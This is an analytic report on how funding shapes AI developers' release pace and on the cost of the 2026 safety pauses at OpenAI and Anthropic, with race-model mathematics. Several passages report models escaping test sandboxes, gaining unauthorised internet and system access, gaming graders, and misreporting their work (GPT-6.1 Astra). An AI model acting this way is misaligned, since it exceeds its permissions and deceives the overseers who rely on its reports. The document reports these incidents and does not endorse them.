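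Google planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but postponed it without giving a reason, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията*, a Bulgarian account of a Reuters report. In late July Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that Google was still testing the model. He admitted that the company needed to get better at programming tools, and said it was already putting much of its compute into training Gemini 4. Google's next flagship release was Gemini 4 Argon, in October.

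Pichai's remarks suggest that Gemini 3.5 Pro was too weak to compete, and nothing public suggests that Google held it back as too dangerous. The delay is still evidence that a rich parent company can withstand such setbacks. Google's cloud revenue grew by 82 per cent in the quarter when the model was due, because customers were renting chips regardless of Gemini's progress. A developer that sells little except its own models would probably have lost a larger share of its revenue.

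Investors noticed the delay. Analysts pressed Pichai about it on the July call, and Alphabet's shares fell by 3 or 4 per cent that evening, although the higher spending forecast also contributed. Two weeks later, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up daily control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, runs Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports directly to Pichai, according to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

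Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, notes that the restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures. Hassabis explained it differently, saying he felt AGI was close and wanted time to think about the big picture. Pichai told staff in a message that "we have to continue to move fast". Hassabis, the founder who had asked Google for independence, no longer runs the unit day to day.

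In October Google also announced a restricted model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which has advanced cybersecurity abilities. It said only some trusted cyber defenders would get the model at first. This was a modest sacrifice, because Google could still sell Argon to everyone else. OpenAI, which needed investors far more than Google did, gave up more when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Google had two more new models, Hydrogen and Neon, by mid-November. With Argon and Carbon, that made four in about six weeks. Alphabet's profits allow DeepMind to wait, but in 2026 it mostly did not.

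### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, partly because people believed it had built a model close to the frontier for less than $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplied the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

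| Stage of the final run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The number of chip-hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2,664,000 chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 35 per cent of its peak speed at ordinary precision. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at a lower precision, where the chips' peak speed is twice as high, so it did not need extraordinary performance from them.

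DeepSeek-V3's final training run was cheap because it used few operations, and DeepSeek's achievement was to get a good model out of so few. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 took about 150 times as many operations and cost about 90 times as much, so each operation cost less for Grok 4 than for V3.

DeepSeek's report warns readers that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out several other costs:

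- The purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At $40,000 for each chip with its share of the server and network, they would have cost about $82 million.
- Salaries and data.
- Other models, including R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released a few weeks later.
- Serving the finished model to users.

If V3's final run took the same share of research compute spending as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai (23 and 12 per cent), DeepSeek spent roughly $24 million to $46 million on research compute in total. That is several times the widely quoted cost of the final run, but less than a hundredth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

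### From a hedge fund to outside investors

A wealthy founder could pay bills of that size. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015 that trades using mathematical models. Forbes' *Koliko je bogat vlasnik DeepSeeka* reports that in early 2025 he owned about 84 per cent of DeepSeek, and that the company seemed to have no investors besides him and three co-founders. Nobody outside the company could demand growth or profit. Its only paid product at the time was access to its models for software developers, which cost $2.19 per million tokens of output when OpenAI charged $60.

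That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside round. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, have no votes, and cannot sell for five years.

Investors on these terms can do very little to hurry a release. If a late model reduces DeepSeek's value, they can't vote against Liang, and they can't sell their stakes before 2031. A state-backed Chinese AI fund is the exception. It invested directly, has votes and can sell when it likes, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. As a government fund, it may care more about China's position in AI than about profit, so it could press for faster releases.

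Four months later, on 6 October, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was close to securing at least another 80 billion yuan ($12 billion), with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest investors. The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*, which carried the report, adds that the company had sought about 50 billion yuan and might raise nearly 100 billion.

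The round had not closed at that point. Bloomberg's anonymous sources based their estimate of the upper figure on signed term sheets and warned that details could change. DeepSeek did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Bloomberg expected a stock market listing in early 2027, but Reuters had reported in September that DeepSeek had hired a bank to prepare for one and had not decided on its timing or size.

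### Did cheapness reduce the need for capital?

The October round alone would pay for V3's final training run more than 2,000 times over. DeepSeek needs the money because it now works at a much larger scale. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, nearly 80 times the number it used to train V3. In NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding*, two Bloomberg Intelligence analysts attribute the change to the rising cost of developing models and processing tokens for customers.

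DeepSeek's low prices add to the problem. The Decoder calculates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model costs about one thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 per output token. Such prices attract a lot of use, which requires more chips, but each user brings in little money to buy them. The Bloomberg analysts doubt that DeepSeek can easily satisfy shareholders who want more profit while keeping prices low enough to suit China's policy of spreading AI widely.

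Efficiency saved DeepSeek money. It let the company come close to the frontier with a hedge fund's money and put off outside fundraising for three years. But once DeepSeek wanted to stay there and serve millions of people, it needed outside investors too. If the October round closes at $12 billion, DeepSeek will have raised about $19 billion from outsiders and its founder in 2026, compared with the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by September.

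DeepSeek released its largest models slowly while Liang was funding it. V4 came out in April 2026, sixteen months after V3, with smaller updates in between. The gap could be due to patience or, just as plausibly, a shortage of chips. Comments widely attributed to Liang in the summer of 2026 focused on how China relied on Nvidia's chips and continued to lag behind the United States. DeepSeek briefly suspended its fundraising after the comments spread online.

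A long gap between models also doesn't prove that a developer is careful about safety. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so anyone can run them. It cannot withdraw a model from people who have already copied it, so each release is a bigger decision than one by OpenAI or Google, which can switch a model off. Liang has told investors that he will keep publishing open models and that he cares more about advancing the technology than making money. His own ambition to reach AGI could make him hurry even without pressure from investors.

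### Safe Superintelligence: one product, no deadline

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, the founders promised one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model that would keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" and let the company "scale in peace".

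SSI later told people it would release nothing before it reached superintelligence, AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A developer without a product has no customers to lose and no cost of serving them. It also has no revenue, so investors pay for everything and can't use sales figures to judge how the work is going.

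Investors valued Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at $5 billion in September 2024 and at $30 billion to $32 billion the following spring, when it raised $2 billion and had about 20 employees. Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum in July 2026. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites a report that the sum was several billion dollars, and adds that SSI had already raised more than $3 billion.

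Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and the total at $7 billion. These figures are inconsistent if SSI had more than $3 billion before, so one of them is probably wrong. Globes also expects SSI to return the money to Nvidia by buying its processors, much as OpenAI does with its suppliers. Nvidia and SSI said the deal would let SSI increase its compute tenfold within a year. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the deal includes Nvidia's latest system.

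A tenfold increase would use up money much faster. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, $7 billion would pay for about four years of 0.2 gigawatts, which is what OpenAI used at the end of 2023, but only ten months of a full gigawatt. SSI is free of commercial pressure until its money runs low, and then it has to persuade investors to fund it again.

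### Sutskever reconsiders

Before Nvidia invested, Sutskever had already begun to doubt the plan to release nothing. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw an advantage in staying out of the daily competition between products, which forces developers into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take longer than he expected and because people understand powerful AI much better when they can see and use it. He had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually, and expected to do so even if SSI went straight for superintelligence.

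The first reason has a financial side, because a company without revenue can afford a short wait more easily than a long one. Sutskever's second reason is about safety, and OpenAI has long made a similar argument for its own releases. Critics can reply that the argument is also convenient, because it presents selling a product as a public service. It is more persuasive for a well-tested model that developers can withdraw than for one they release to please investors.

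Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model in August 2026, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, said he had access to a new model and called it the most important release of the year, but did not name the developer. Rumours suggested that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after training. Both men's firms would profit if people believed SSI had made a breakthrough.

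SSI had apparently not released a model to the public by mid-November. Releasing one that falls short of superintelligence would break the vow the Journal reported, though SSI could still claim to be building a single product in stages.

Globes mentions an unattributed estimate that some of SSI's investors, who include Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia, were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Such pressure would be what the argument about capital predicts. However, Sutskever had publicly changed his mind nine months earlier, so investors may only have been pushing him towards something he already wanted to do.

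SSI has gone longer without a release than any other developer with this much money. It has published no research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is giving up sales by holding back a finished model or has not yet had a model worth releasing.

### Comparing the three

| | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Alphabet, from its profits and lately also from new shares and debt | High-Flyer at first, and outside investors since June 2026 | Venture investors and Nvidia |
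| What the payer can demand | Anything an owner can, including new leadership | Very little, apart from the state fund | Unknown, but SSI will probably have to ask for more money |
| Pace of releases | Slow before ChatGPT, fast since | Sixteen months between its two largest models | No public release in over two years |

The two younger companies released major models less often than Google did, which fits the idea that customers and fundraising push developers to release models faster. But other differences could also explain the gap. Alphabet employs roughly 190,000 people and SSI a little over 50, while DeepSeek works under American export controls and depends on the goodwill of the Chinese government. Liang and Sutskever also both started with an unusual interest in research, and investors who wanted quick profits could have put their money elsewhere, so the two companies may have been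 slow because of who runs them.

Comparing each developer with its own past avoids some of these problems. Google sped up when a rival appeared, although it had not changed how it paid for AI. This is the clearest evidence here that rivalry causes haste. Sutskever moved towards earlier release before Nvidia's money arrived, and he cited his own judgements about safety and timing. Neither case shows investors forcing a developer to release a model early.

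The need for capital is harder to dispute. Alphabet, DeepSeek and SSI had very different ways of paying for AI, but all three took large sums from outside within about two months in the summer of 2026. None of those deals gave the new investors an obvious way to set a release date. A stock market listing might give DeepSeek's investors one, because shareholders who can sell at any time would join those who have to wait five years. If DeepSeek lists in 2027 under the same founder, comparing its release dates before and after the listing would be a better test of investors' influence than any comparison with Google.

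## The pauses of 2026 and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training, testing or releases several times in 2026, citing safety or security. These pauses are the strongest evidence against the claim that fixed bills and investor expectations make it impossible for capital-intensive developers to slow down, although most lasted only days or weeks.

### What stopped, and for how long

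Many of the pauses followed incidents that became public in July. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later post *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and press reports.

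| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How long | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | Testing and repair of existing tasks | About a month | Faulty tasks outpaced the checks on them | A new review of each repaired task |
| July to August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Products on sale | Over by 31 August | Models reached real systems during tests | Stronger isolation, live monitoring and rules for outside testers |
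| July to August | Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | The same incidents | New monitoring, and manual review of some tasks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some other research, and products | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | Stronger defences and wider monitoring |
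| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | Longer than the two-week pause | The break-in, and early evidence about Astra | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI: parts of Astra's development, and its release | Existing products | Under four weeks | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
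| By mid-September | Meta: launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | Products, including two launches | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Repairs after security testing, and better monitoring |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on the same base model | Cancelled | Failed internal safety tests | A later version that passes |
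| November to January | Anthropic: pre-training of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, and products | At least six weeks | A higher standard, with no incident | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

The entry for Meta comes from ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta pays for its models out of a profitable business, so its delay is weak evidence about developers that depend on investors. The table leaves out Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, which seems to have been postponed because it wasn't capable enough rather than for safety reasons.

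OpenAI paused only part of its development in August. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could access the internet. It restored a more limited service fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that work on products for customers continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Both companies concentrated on reinforcement learning because they thought it was part of the problem. A model that learns by trial and error may also learn to cheat (Fortune, 2026).

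The delay to Astra had a separate cause, since the model had no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow its work on Astra until it had the safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI had written this rule before it signed most of its compute contracts, and the rule still affected what the company did, though the recent break-in made it harder to ignore.

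In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had halted its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by then, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had stopped certain tasks rather than all training of a model, but they show how late outsiders can learn of a stop.

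Anthropic had also stopped some work in the spring, before any of the public incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

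In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed the longest training delay. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to protect its models and trade secrets from theft. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The sceptical newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, treats these as the same delay, which the dates make likely. Amodei's reasons went beyond those in the prospectus, as he also wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

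### The price of idle chips

The most direct cost of a pause is computing capacity that a developer pays for and leaves idle. At full capacity, Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are to cost about $3.1 billion a month, or about $103 million a day. If Anthropic left all of that capacity idle for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's autumn pause, the cost would be:

11 × $103 million ≈ $1.1 billion

That is under 1 per cent of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. The company would owe the money either way, so the calculation measures waste rather than extra spending.

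The next table extends the calculation to longer pauses. It also shows what it would cost Anthropic to idle everything it must pay for in the year to September 2027, a total of $70.7 billion, or $194 million a day. The percentages are shares of its cash and short-term investments in June.

| Capacity left wholly idle | 11 days | Six weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX contracts at full capacity | $1.1 billion (0.9%) | $4.3 billion (3.3%) | $18.6 billion (14%) |
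| All commitments due in the year | $2.1 billion (1.6%) | $8.1 billion (6.2%) | $35.4 billion (27%) |

A similar estimate for OpenAI is rougher. At Epoch AI's price, the capacity it was using at the end of 2025 would cost around $16 billion a year, so 11 idle days would have wasted nearly $500 million. OpenAI had more capacity by September 2026, so its actual pause would have wasted more, but still little compared with the $11 billion it had raised by early November.

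Real pauses waste much less than this. When OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning in August, its customers kept using ChatGPT and researchers kept training smaller models. Spare research chips can also serve customers. Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter, so each chip freed by its paused training could in principle have replaced one it was renting at a premium. If Anthropic found other uses for three-quarters of the SpaceX capacity during an 11-day pause, the waste would fall from $1.1 billion to less than $300 million.

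Moving capacity takes time and doesn't always work. Engineers have to load different software, and a cluster that a company has isolated for secret research may be unsuitable for serving customers. A developer with weak demand would also have no customers waiting for the spare chips.

The safeguards that a developer adds during a pause can cost more than the pause. OpenAI wrote that its security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $5 billion of inference a year would cost another $1 billion. Deutscher (2026) suggests in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that the extra computing could eventually lead OpenAI to raise its prices. By comparison, experts told Forlini that the compute for investigating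 the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

### Lost sales

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the quarter when it paused training tasks. That is little evidence of what the pause cost, because a pause in training reduces sales only later, if it delays the next model.

A cancelled release costs revenue sooner. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so it might well have attracted customers. But it was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that safety involved "a trade-off" and said the model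 "didn't quite meet the bar".

Without GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI lost only the revenue the model would have added. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, so if the model would have raised that by 5 per cent, each month without it cost about $210 million. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a model that misled customers or acted without their permission might have driven some away. OpenAI can also still use part of the work it paid for. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it has to repeat some of the reinforcement learning but none of the pre-training.

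Anthropic gave up the most time with Claude Mythos. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said in an October post that the company held the model back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic gave selected partners access in April. Although most customers could not use its best model during those months, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. It might have grown faster with an earlier release.

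The restriction may also have had benefits. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the controlled release could improve Anthropic's standing with companies' security chiefs and other business customers. According to Fortune, Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity company Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's fears of misuse but thought the company might have had other motives as well. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and a wide release would have needed chips that were already serving paying customers.

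### Lost position

A developer that stops may also fall behind its rivals, and that loss is much harder to estimate. It depends on what rivals do during the pause, whether customers who leave come back, and how much the delayed model would have helped build the next one. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is also almost as long as a typical lead at the frontier, which lasts seven weeks.

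A pause of the same length also loses more progress when development is faster. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that rate, a six-week delay in 2026 loses roughly as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself, so a late model could also slow the research that leads to its successor.

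The cost of a six-week delay is uncertain because it depends on whether the delay holds back one model's revenue or all of the company's growth. Anthropic's run rate grew by about $10 billion in October, the month after it released Opus 5.5. If its next model would add the same amount but arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses about $1.2 billion of revenue, once. If the delay instead sets back the company's entire growth by six weeks, then for as long as revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47 per cent a quarter, it would be about 16 per cent lower at any later date than it would have been without the delay. Measured against October's run rate of $81 billion, that is about $13 billion a year.

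The higher figure is an extreme case because it assumes that Anthropic recovers none of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up part of the delay. Still, the gap between the two figures explains why developers worry more about their position than about idle chips. Anthropic can calculate what its chips cost each day, but it cannot know in advance whether a short delay will lose it one month's advantage or a lasting share of the market.

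Anthropic released two models while OpenAI's frontier training was paused. It launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the 11-day pause began. It launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, when the training was still on hold, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI did not lift the pause or release the failed model in response. It did release GPT-6 Sol and Luna during the pause, in the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

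### Staff, investors and courts

A pause also diverts staff from other work. By late November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Many came from the teams that train models and run them for customers. Most would otherwise have been working on better or cheaper models, and that lost work does not appear as a separate cost in the accounts.

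A pause can also help a developer keep its staff. Several people responsible for safety had left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Nobody can check that, but both companies compete for researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and OpenAI had seen in 2023 how much damage a threatened walkout could do.

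Investors showed little sign of punishing the pauses. OpenAI was discussing a large funding round during the September pause, and press reports attributed investors' later doubts to its revenue and the cost of data centres. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. At most, this shows that the delay did not cause an obvious sell-off; it is poor evidence that shareholders welcomed it. MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. The shares were also volatile. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that they had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, below the issue price of $83. They had already risen by about a quarter from that low before the announcement.

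OpenAI also had legal reasons to stop. Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to restrict the company's new models unless they had independent oversight, and the Senate was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune. OpenAI could reasonably have preferred a short voluntary pause to a longer one imposed by a court. Its need for capital might even have encouraged caution, because another serious incident could have frightened investors before a listing.

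### Room to stop, or stops that cost little?

These companies may have been able to pause because they had enough capital. Anthropic is the better example, since its cash covered nearly two years of payments and it accepted a longer training delay than OpenAI did. But its listing had raised $81 billion just before Amodei made the delay public, so the delay is weak evidence of what a company short of cash would do. OpenAI had large operating losses and still needed new investors, yet it paused twice and cancelled a major release, so a developer can afford a short pause even without Anthropic's reserves.

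The sceptical explanation, that the stops were short, followed public incidents and spared the products that earned revenue, fits OpenAI's two training pauses well. Both followed incidents that were already public or soon would be, both ended within about two weeks, and customers kept their products throughout. Axios wrote in August that both companies were taking precautions, but "neither is stopping".

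It fits other cases less well. Anthropic's work in the spring halted most new product features before any of the incidents had become public, and no incident prompted its winter delay. Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra would both have earned revenue, but each developer had a slightly older model to sell instead, which limited the sacrifice. Amodei goes further and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

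A short pause can still serve its purpose. If a developer can fix a security flaw in 11 days, it has no reason to wait for 60. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued in August that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. But developers decide for themselves when they have met the standard, and each extra week makes it more tempting to decide that they have. Freedman expected the length of the pauses to depend on market pressure as well as on how hard it is to verify that a model is safe.

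Given the costs above, a developer with access to cash can pause for a few weeks despite its fixed payments for compute. A pause of several months is more serious, because idle capacity and delayed revenue add up and rivals have time to overtake. None of the training pauses in 2026 lasted that long. The four months without a general release of Mythos come closest, but Anthropic could keep developing the model and its successors during that time.

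Anthropic is also trying a smaller, repeated pause. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research intended to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic can still serve its customers. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which research is exempt.

Outsiders could verify little about the longer stops either. Only Anthropic knows when it originally intended to start pre-training, although a false statement in a prospectus would expose it to legal action. OpenAI tested its own repairs before it resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a review describing new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*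 (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that neither group had verified the fixes.

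## Slowing down together: models of races and the proposals of 2026

The pauses of 2026 showed that a developer can stop part of its work on its own for a few weeks, but a stop of several months could let rivals overtake it. If all the leading developers slowed down at once, each would keep its place. A developer can therefore want a slower race and still refuse to slow down first.

### A race between two teams

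*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem with some simple mathematics. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins and takes everything. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

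A team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- Its own AI works: 1
- A rival's AI works: 1 − e
- A disaster: 0

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ sets how much capability matters. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by a lot, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

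Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start by taking every precaution. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so the cut raises its expected payoff by 0.01. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival does the same.

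They keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. With n teams, that happens when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Here s is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster.

Each team still wins half the time, but its payoff has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. If only one team went back to full safety, it would win just one race in eight, and its payoff would halve again. The risk of disaster would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent.

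If both teams agreed to take every precaution, they would each get 0.50 again. But either team could then secretly cut its safety to 0.82, which would raise its own payoff to 0.54 and leave its honest rival with 0.33. So the teams need a way to check that each is keeping the agreement, as well as the agreement itself.

The table gives the risk of disaster for other values, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

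| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when winning depends more on capability than on taking risks.

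The researchers were surprised to find that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to win. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader also has to worry about the team just behind. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.3. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, because the second team would then have to drop below zero to win. Frontier developers are closer to this situation than to ignorance of each other's capability, since they publish test results and try each other's products.

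These results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes everything, the race happens once, and safety only slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected to the last assumption because an AI may need some kinds of safety to be useful at all. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was dishonest about its work, fits that objection. The leader also doesn't take everything in today's market, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues. The race model would fit better if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead kept growing.

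### Putting money into the race

The model leaves out money. In it, a team that prioritizes safety gives up only its place in the race, whereas a real developer also pays for compute while it waits.

A simple way to add this is to charge each team for its precautions, say 0.001 for every 0.01 of safety. With two teams, and μ and e both at 1, each team then chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 60 per cent. With e at 0.5 and no information, the teams choose a safety level of 0.8, where without the charge they took every precaution, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent.

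Large commitments can also increase e itself. A developer that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars may go bankrupt if a rival takes its customers, so it has reason to fear losing even to a rival it likes and trusts. An agreement to slow down would reduce that fear, but the developer would still have to pay its suppliers every month. A proposal for pacing therefore has to address both the fear of losing and the payments.

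*Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), by James Brander and Tracy Lewis, models a related effect of debt. Two firms first choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested, and lenders bear any further loss. A firm with a lot of debt therefore gives little weight to its results in a weak market. It chooses its output for a strong market, where extra production is most profitable, and so produces more.

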